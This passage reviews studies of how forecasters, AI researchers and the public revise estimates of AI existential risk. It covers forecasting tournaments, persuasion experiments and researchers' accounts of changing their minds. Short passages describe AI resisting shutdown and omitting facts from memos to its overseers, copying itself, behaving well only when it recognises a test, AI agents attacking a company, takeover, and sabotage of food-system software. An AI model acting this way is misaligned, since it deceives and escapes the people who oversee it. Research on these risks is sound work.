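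The sceptics' low estimates also make any crux look weak on average, because someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried. An answer they don't expect could still move them a long way. If testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would take the same person from 0.1% to roughly 50%. However, alarming events in AI are rarely independent, and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what people would think if several happened together.

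For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would move to 1% if superforecasters as a group reached 5%. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't move. Rosenberg and colleagues think peers have this influence mostly because people assume that a colleague they trust must have learned something important, though some of it may be conformity.

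This also explains why learning whether alignment researchers change their minds could be expected to widen the gap. The gap would shrink if they did, but both groups think they probably won't. In that case, the median concerned participant's estimate would rise to 32%, while the sceptics' would not change.

### One crux worked through

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would report the abilities in the table's first row. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median pair on this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

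| | Chance of such a report by 2030 | Estimate now | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They start 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reports the abilities, both become more worried, but Yael moves much further and the gap grows to 30.3 points. If METR doesn't report them, Yael becomes less worried and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.

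To find the average, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two probabilities of a report into one, about 22%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than before. Their own figure is 21.48, apparently because they reduced the 22.7 points by 5.35%, which was the reduction in their logarithmic measure.

How much we should expect Yael and Blake to converge depends on whose probability of the report we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as at the start, because a consistent person can't expect her own estimate to move on average, and Blake's hardly moves. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because he thinks the report is unlikely and so expects Yael's estimate to fall. Most of the apparent convergence therefore reflects their current disagreement about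 who will turn out to be right.

Blake is atypical in one respect, since the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold after such a report. But it would still be 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant given the same test result.

### Different starting points

The two groups disagreed about the next few years, often by a factor of five or more, but they disagreed far more about what events in those years would prove. There were signs of this in the 2022 tournament, where the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions.

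They also agreed on some points about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So they hardly disagreed about the first factor in p(doom), whether anyone builds very capable AI. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the median was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants.

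The concerned group expected the bad outcomes much sooner than the sceptics did. Its median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. A sceptic can therefore accept much of the case for worry and still assign a very low probability to those outcomes this century.

The two groups also disagreed about how likely AI is to kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, whether or not anyone survives. The median sceptic put the chance at 1%, ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's median was 32%.

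Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions, which led each group to place the burden of proof on the other. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong reasons to believe that humanity would suddenly end. The concerned participants began from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived, and wanted strong reasons to believe that humans would be an exception.

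The sceptics and Yael used the same argument. The sceptics pointed out that extinction requires many things to go wrong, each of which might not happen. Yael replied that, to her, survival also requires many things to go right. Multiplying probabilities can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on which outcome a person treats as the default.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to arguments with several theoretical steps and said they would respond to real demonstrations. One complained of risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence". The concerned group thought that waiting for a demonstration could mean waiting too long, and that past rates are a poor guide to a technology with no precedent.

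In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general sense of how fragile the world is would explain that, but special insight into neural networks wouldn't.

"Worldview" is still partly a label for the disagreement that other explanations failed to account for, and the evidence for it comes from only 22 hand-picked people. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters by background. Machine-learning researchers who dismiss the risk may have technical reasons that the participants hardly discussed.

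### Whose forecasts were better

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI. This is how much probability each had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
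| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems got there in July 2025.

The experts had given each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability. These results aren't independent, because one general improvement in language models could have caused all four. If they were independent, they would together favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the real ratio is probably much closer to the figure for a single question.

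Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting faster progress than the superforecasters did made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

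Experts and superforecasters both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably more than being an expert or a superforecaster did.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's scores on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This matters for the dispute about existential risk because neither side can claim on this evidence that the best forecasters agree with it.

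Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, had seemed to favour the sceptics. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, both far below the medians for their groups. But the second figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their higher scores therefore don't show that superforecasters are better at predicting what will happen in 2100.

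The underestimates matter more for timelines than for p(doom), at least among people who were already 90% sure that very capable AI would arrive by 2100. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### A panel that keeps answering

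The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, is designed to track how participants' views change over time. It includes more than 300 experts (among them computer scientists, economists and policy specialists), about 60 superforecasters, and a sample of the public. They answer a new set of questions roughly every month and explain their forecasts. The Institute plans to continue the panel until 2028.

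In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The 2022 tournament had a question with the same threshold, so the answers are worth comparing. The 2026 medians come from Insider.gr, which draws on a Bloomberg article, and the 2022 medians come from Hadshar.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
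|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' figure fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, during four years of rapid progress in AI. Different groups of experts gave the two figures, which could easily account for the fall. The 2022 figure comes from 30 AI specialists in a tournament that recruited heavily from effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the main threats to humanity. About 42% of all the experts in that tournament had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 2026 panel is ten times larger and much broader.

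The superforecasters are a better comparison because the main qualification for the group was the same in both years. Their estimates for 2050 and 2100 barely changed. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though nearly half of the period it covered had already passed without a catastrophe. This is consistent with superforecasters shortening their timelines without becoming much more worried about the century as a whole. However, the two groups may overlap only partly, and differences between numbers as small as 0.01% and 0.1% depend a lot on how people round.

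Repeating a question to a panel and counting only the people who answered both times rules out changes in membership as the cause of a shift in the panel's views. But panelists who think about AI every month for three years may come to hold different views from colleagues who don't.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios described by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, compared with 5% overall. An expert near the median who became convinced that progress is rapid should therefore roughly double their estimate.

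Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. This resembles the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky about learning from weaker systems. An expert could accept every forecast about AI capabilities without taking a side in that dispute.

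### Does seeing other people's ratings help?

Participants in the tournament and the paired study had to argue with each other. A Delphi study is anonymous and less confrontational, which should make it easier for participants to change their answers without embarrassment.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the MIT Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and copying itself.

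These numbers are much higher than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 0.3% by 2030, mainly because the threshold is much lower. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The panel's threshold was a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also included harms that are hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, and reported means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards.

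These averages can't show whether seeing other people's ratings led anyone to change their own. Even if the ratings converged between rounds, there could be several reasons. Saeri and colleagues expect some disagreement to disappear because it came only from people understanding a definition differently, and clearing that up isn't a change of mind about AI. Others might be persuaded by a peer's reasons, or just move towards the majority view. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but people may still assume that the majority is right.

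A better test would compare each expert's ratings before and after seeing the other experts' responses, and check whether experts changed their ratings more when they saw good written reasons than when they saw only ratings. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can look for changes in individual experts' ratings. Separating the effect of the reasons from that of the ratings would take an experiment in which some experts, chosen at random, see only the ratings.

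## Experiments and before-and-after studies of persuasion

Hardly anyone has run a controlled experiment on whether arguments change AI researchers' minds. Field came close when he gave his respondents short passages to read, but he found no significant effect. Other studies either used conversations with researchers, without a comparison group, or tested the public. In most of them, people's views shifted by only a few percentage points, and the direction depended on whether they also heard opposing arguments.

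### An hour with an interviewer

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers individually and presented the case for worrying about AI risk. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates's write-up of eleven of the conversations, describes 40-to-60-minute Zoom calls with paid participants who had answered a cold email. The email asked for their views on the future of AI and didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced the share of participants who already worried about it. However, few people replied, and 38 of the 97 were PhD students.

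Gates first asked when AI might be able to replace all current human jobs, and then introduced the alignment argument by asking the researcher to imagine an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The argument was that nobody knows how to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so the AI may pursue something slightly different, and a highly intelligent system that does this is dangerous.

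Gates also argued that an AI chief executive would notice that its plans fail whenever someone switches it off. If people had to approve its plans from a one-page memo, it could leave out whatever they would object to. It would need no survival instinct to do this, only a goal that is easier to reach if nobody interferes.

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. For the shutdown argument, at least 15 of 91 did both. Some of these people may have changed their minds, while others may have accepted the argument only under certain conditions. Researchers gave several reasons for rejecting the alignment argument:

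- Engineers will solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- They will test systems before releasing them and catch what goes wrong.
- They won't write an objective that causes the problem.
- Humans also fail to do what others want, and the world copes.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

People who objected to the shutdown argument mostly said that engineers would choose a better objective or that humans and other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI.

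Opinions differed by research field. Among computer-vision researchers, 57% never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 18% of those who worked on present-day safety, privacy, fairness and related topics. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and one assistant categorized most of the answers, so small differences mean little.

### Whether the interviews had a lasting effect

Some researchers revised their timelines during the call. Thirty said at some point that AI of this kind would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date. The analysts checked four of these nine transcripts, and in each one the date came after the "never", which suggests that the researcher had changed their mind. Four of the nine still thought it would take more than 200 years.

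Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if the interview was frustrating them. If none of the 39 people Gates didn't ask had changed their minds, the share among all 97 would be 25%.

About five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. This is the only evidence of lasting effects in these studies. It comes from real researchers, and the response rate was unusually high. ChatGPT had not come out yet, so its release can't explain the answers.

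Gates didn't ask researchers which way their beliefs had changed, so someone who became surer that the worry was silly could also have answered yes. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (about 21 of 47) than everyone else (about 21 of 35). So we can't treat the 51% as the share Gates persuaded. The figure also relies on researchers' own accounts of what influenced them, which they gave to the person who had interviewed and paid them.

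The 15% figure for people who did something new is more informative, because people are less likely to report an action just to be polite. Those who had accepted the alignment argument were about twice as likely to have done something new. Of the 13 people who had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of them had done anything new. If each had a 15% chance of acting, this would happen about one time in six. The result may be chance, but saying they might be interested doesn't seem to predict much about whether people act.

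### What researchers like to read

Gates then worked with Collin Burns on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a study of written arguments and recorded talks. About 28 randomly selected authors from major machine-learning conferences rated eight short introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 for how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one.

A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, followed by Gates's talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models. The pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell ranked in the middle, followed by Paul Christiano's. Ajeya Cotra's essay and Joe Carlsmith's talk ranked last. Both argue at length that AI could cause a catastrophe, and people already worried about AI tend to admire them. Readers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis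 on fear. They wanted evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers.

Gates and Burns measured whether people liked a text, not whether it changed their minds, so their study doesn't show that researchers would worry more if the case came from a colleague and included some experiments. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. His main point is that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow, and a researcher can agree with that and carry on as before. The low scores for Cotra and Carlsmith may therefore reflect dislike of their conclusion rather than their style.

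Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, since it came near the top even though it is about alignment and existential risk throughout. One commenter suggested that it did well because it reports what other researchers think and deals with their objections. The raters also knew that Gates was running the study, which may have helped.

The ranking is rough. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small. All the participants received the materials in the same order, with the authors' names on them. Participants who had just read Steinhardt may have judged Carlsmith more harshly than if they had read Carlsmith first, and a famous name may make the same sentence sound less speculative. Swapping the names at random would test the effect of the names, but Gates doubted that they would have the time, money or access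 to researchers to do it.

### Ten arguments and one about music

AI Impacts, which runs the big survey of AI researchers, measured changes in p(doom) directly, but among members of the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls with about 570 people in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would be to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one argument and estimated again.

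The table groups the ten arguments in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* by how much they raised people's estimates.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise | Human non-alignment | AI gives some people enough power to impose a future that others would find catastrophic |
| Largest rise | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them |
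| Largest rise | Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI would dominate humans in the same way |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Very capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people hand over most of them |
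| Low | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so they may do harm that nobody expected |
| Low | Multi-agent dynamics | AI makes competition fiercer, which can produce results that nobody wants |
| Low | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks |
| Lowest | Expert opinion | Typical experts give a probability of 0.4% to 5% |

The most persuasive arguments were about people misusing AI or losing track of events. The central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, about capable systems with the wrong goals, ranked in the middle.

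Expert opinion probably did worst because participants started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%, and someone at 11% who learns that experts say 5% at most has a good reason to lower their estimate. The same information might raise the estimate of a researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand, so the public's ranking of arguments may not apply to researchers.

The effects were tiny. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 7% of the time. Only about 45 people read each argument, so a few different answers could have changed the order of the table.

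As a control, AI Impacts included an eleventh argument that AI might threaten humanity, whose only explanation was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. So people who call an argument compelling may not be responding to its content. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

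In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Estimates rose overall in the later polls that left out the counterarguments. The polls were small and informal, but adding a few lines of counterargument seems to have reversed the effect.

### An evening at Harvard

Much larger shifts appeared in March 2026, when Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

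*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because it can only jump from one range to another. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

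The change depended on how much people said they had heard about the subject before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

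The experts' fall is weak evidence because it comes from two people. It is more interesting that none of the ten experts moved up. If experts were as likely to move up as the audience as a whole, the chance of this would be about 2%. If they were as likely to as the people who had heard a great deal, it would be about 8%, so they may not differ from that group. The experts were also self-identified, and their expertise wasn't checked.

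Before the talk, estimates were about the same at every level of familiarity, so greater initial worry doesn't explain why the estimates of people familiar with the subject didn't change. Afterwards, the people who knew least gave the highest estimates. This differs from Field's finding that researchers who knew safety terms worried more, perhaps because everyone at the Harvard talk had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title.

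Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper, so he helped to measure his own persuasiveness. The paper reports the data openly and lists many of its own weaknesses, but a study by someone with no stake in the answer would be more convincing. The study also had no control group of people who heard an unrelated talk, or at least answered the survey twice without hearing a talk, so we can't tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments and how much from an hour spent thinking about extinction. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who were unimpressed may have been more likely to skip the second.

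People rated their prior familiarity only after the event, which may have biased their answers. Someone whose views Soares had just changed might decide in hindsight that they had known very little, while someone whose views hadn't changed might decide that they had already heard the arguments. This would produce at least part of the pattern in the table even if familiarity made no difference. Asking the question before the event would have avoided this problem.

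Kestin and Soares also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people had really changed their views. This is weak evidence, because a good speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

### The Munk Debate

The result went the other way in a debate that gave sceptics equal time. On June 22, 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. 92% said they might change their minds.

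The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first reported 61% in favour and later corrected this to 64%. The results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people voted by email. If worried people were slightly less likely to vote, that alone could account for the whole swing. The format also favours the minority. If each side persuades exactly 10% of its opponents, the worried side loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, falling from 67% to 63.6%, almost exactly the final result. LeCun and Mitchell could therefore have won without being more persuasive than Bengio and Tegmark.

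Six days later, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. This is the net change, so many more people may have switched in opposite directions. In the example, ten people in every hundred changed sides. The vote also doesn't measure changes in p(doom), because the motion gives no probability. Someone could lower their estimate from 60% to 5% and still think that AI poses a threat.

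Von Wendt had expected the worried side to win easily. He thought LeCun and Mitchell's arguments were weaker but more familiar to a lay audience, such as that people have often feared new technology and that the press likes scary stories. One commenter thought the sceptics had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio. He explained that LeCun and Mitchell had said only things he already knew and agreed with.

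### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Mitchell also argued in the debate that worrying about existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. One researcher who declined AI Impacts' survey raised a similar objection. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim on the public.

In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of the risks of AI, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Those who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about current problems. Hoes, one of the researchers, said in a summary quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that people consistently gave priority to bias, misinformation and job losses over what she calls "sci-fi doom".

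This is much stronger evidence than the Harvard study or the Munk votes, because the samples were large and Hoes and Gilardi assigned the messages at random. It counts against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. It doesn't settle whether research funders or conference organisers neglect present harms, since funding and conference time are limited. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claims only that the distraction isn't automatic. She and Gilardi also didn't test AI researchers, who may have firmer views about which problems deserve attention.

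### How far an argument moves people, and why newcomers move further

Researchers start from much lower estimates, so these results are easier to apply to them as changes in odds. The average change at Harvard, from 50.5% to 56.9%, multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The 12-point rise among people who had heard only a little multiplies them by about 1.6. A researcher who started at 5% and responded as strongly would move to between 6% and 8%, which is a small change after an hour with one of the best-known advocates of the doomer position. This estimate assumes that a sceptical researcher is as receptive as someone who bought a ticket or queued for a seat.

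Nobody has checked whether these changes last. The Harvard audience answered right after the talk, and AI Impacts asked for new estimates within the same questionnaire. Gates waited five months but recorded no probabilities. When forecasters were paid to argue with each other for months, the sceptics hardly changed their views.

If people are consistent, an argument should change newcomers' views more, because people who already know it have adjusted for it. The same reasoning explains why the commenter on the Munk Debate moved away from the side he agreed with. Gates had the impression that researchers who had never thought about timelines were the most willing to revise them. Of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before.

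But people who know the arguments may also keep their views because they know the counterarguments. A newcomer at Harvard heard the full case for catastrophe, but heard the objections mostly as questions for Soares to answer. If she later reads LeCun, her estimate of the risk may fall again, and the first AI Impacts poll suggests that it might not take much to lower it. A less flattering explanation is that experts don't want to abandon a position they have defended in public.

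If newcomers learned something real, much of their shift should last a few months and persist after they hear a good case for the other side. If they were only impressed by a speaker, it should fade. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning researchers to receive the argument, the objections, both, or an unrelated text, recording how much they knew beforehand, and asking for their p(doom) again six months later.

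## Researchers' own accounts of why they changed their minds

Some well-known researchers say they have changed their minds far more than anyone did in those experiments. People remember their old opinions poorly, so these accounts are most useful when we can compare them with what the researchers said at the time. We can then also ask whether their timelines changed, their estimates of conditional risk, or both.

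### From decades away to a few years

In November 2015, Geoffrey Hinton told the New Yorker that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". He already thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and he remarked that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google and told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. That week he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He remembered his old view accurately. In 2015 he had named 2070, which was then 55 years away.

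For decades, Hinton assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain. He changed his mind about AI risk mainly because he gave up that assumption. Late in his time at Google, he worked on low-power hardware in which each device would learn to exploit its own physical quirks, as a brain does. Whatever such a device learns is useless to any other device and disappears when the hardware fails. Ordinary digital models don't have this problem. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different data and then pool what they learned by averaging the changes to their connections. People can pool knowledge only by talking, which is very slow.

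He also noted that a large language model had around a trillion connections, compared with around 100 trillion in a human brain, yet stored far more facts than any person knows. He concluded that its learning method might be better than the brain's. A sceptic can reply that the model was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may be worse at learning from each page. That weakens the comparison of sizes but not the point about copies, because using many copies is how a model gets through so much text.

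Both arguments are about how capable AI can become, not what a more capable AI would do. In 2015 Hinton was already pessimistic about what such an AI would do, so most of the change in his views seems to have been in how soon he expected it.

His published estimates have hardly changed since. In December 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* reports the same range from a 2025 interview, but for AI taking over. On November 11, 2026, he sounded more alarmed. He had been listening to Paul Christiano's lectures in Toronto, and he called it terrifying that Christiano thought a takeover could happen within 18 months. He planned to tell a group of government leaders about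 this that Friday. This time he was responding to the judgement of a colleague he trusts, the kind of evidence that participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study expected to change their views most.

### Why Bengio had looked away

In a January 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review, Yoshua Bengio said that some people were grossly overestimating the progress of AI. By the summer of 2023 he expected superhuman AI in about 5 to 20 years, and he attributed the change to ChatGPT. At first he had looked for its weaknesses, as many of his colleagues did, but over the following months he came to think that what it could already do mattered more.

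Bengio had come across the arguments for worry years before he changed his mind, and he tried to explain the delay in an August 2023 essay on the psychology of confronting the risk. He wrote that a researcher who has spent a career on AI wants to feel that the work is good for the world, and that it is painful to consider that it might be harmful. He thought this had made it easier for him to accept reassuring arguments without examining them. He gave a shorter explanation in November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, saying that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier but, "like most humans", had concentrated on the good side of his work.

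This plausibly explains why someone might ignore a good argument, but a person who finds comfort in dismissing a danger can still be right to dismiss it. Bengio defends the argument itself in a July 2024 essay that answers objections one at a time. Some of his critics think human-level AI is very far away, some expect it to be kind, and others expect companies to make it safe to protect their profits. His general reply is that nobody knows how to make such a system behave well, so anyone who wants to ignore the risk has to be confident that things will turn out fine anyway. To make his case, he only has to show that this confidence is unjustified.

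His timeline has since moved again. He told CBS News that, after two developments in 2026, he thinks things could go wrong sooner than he had expected. The developments were the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. LawZero, the non-profit he helps to run, has switched to research that could have an effect earlier. This switch is better evidence of his concern than his words are, because reorganising a research programme takes much more effort than saying one is worried.

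His conditional risk seems to have risen as well. He said events since the summer showed that companies don't know how to deal with misalignment. He compares their training methods to teaching drivers to obey the speed limit by rewarding them for arriving early and putting detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and the smartest might hack the detectors. He thinks AI systems already do something similar when they behave well because they recognise a test.

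### Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind within about a year. In June 2022 he described in The Economist how GPT-3 answered nonsensical questions with confident nonsense. He called its answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, after GPT-4 came out, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI would soon eclipse humanity. He said this depressed him and that he thought about it almost every day.

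He described a series of advances rather than a single trigger. Machines beat people at chess, then at Go, and then became good at translation and conversation. He had expected some of these to require something close to a human mind, and each success removed a reason to think the rest were far away. He had always accepted that machines could match people in principle, but had thought it too distant to worry him.

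Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it may seem, because he already feared AI in 2014. In her 2019 book on AI, Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student and LeCun's partner in the Munk Debate, describes a meeting at Google that year where Hofstadter told the engineers he was terrified by what they were doing. He feared that creativity and emotional depth would turn out to be easy to mechanise, which would make human minds seem shallow. He wasn't worried about killer machines. What had changed by 2023 was how soon he expected to be proved right. He gave no probability of extinction, and being eclipsed isn't the same thing, so his case is weak evidence about conditional risk.

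### What coding agents changed

Few people list which of their beliefs changed and which didn't. Noah Smith, an economics blogger rather than an AI researcher, did so in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026).

Three years earlier, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, he had argued that language models wouldn't destroy humanity. They could only talk, so they could kill everyone only by persuading people to destroy themselves or by teaching them how. He still thinks this was right about chatbots. His mistake was to equate chatbots with the technology behind them. Code is also a language, and in some ways an easier one to learn, because a program can be run to see whether it works. He hadn't foreseen that models would write and run software with little supervision.

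That showed him a new way a catastrophe could happen. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines all depend on software, and he expects AI to write nearly all of it soon. An AI that sabotaged this software could starve people without robots or weapons. He is less worried about a robot uprising for now, because to do without people, an AI would have to run mines, chip factories and robot factories by itself, and he thinks robotics is years away from that. He also still expects a truly superintelligent AI to prefer peaceful coexistence.

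Smith's estimate of conditional risk rose because he thought of a scenario that needs less capable AI than he had assumed, while his view of the most capable systems hardly changed. He may not have needed to see coding agents to think of it. He says he should have thought of the starvation scenario in 2023, since it resembles E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*.

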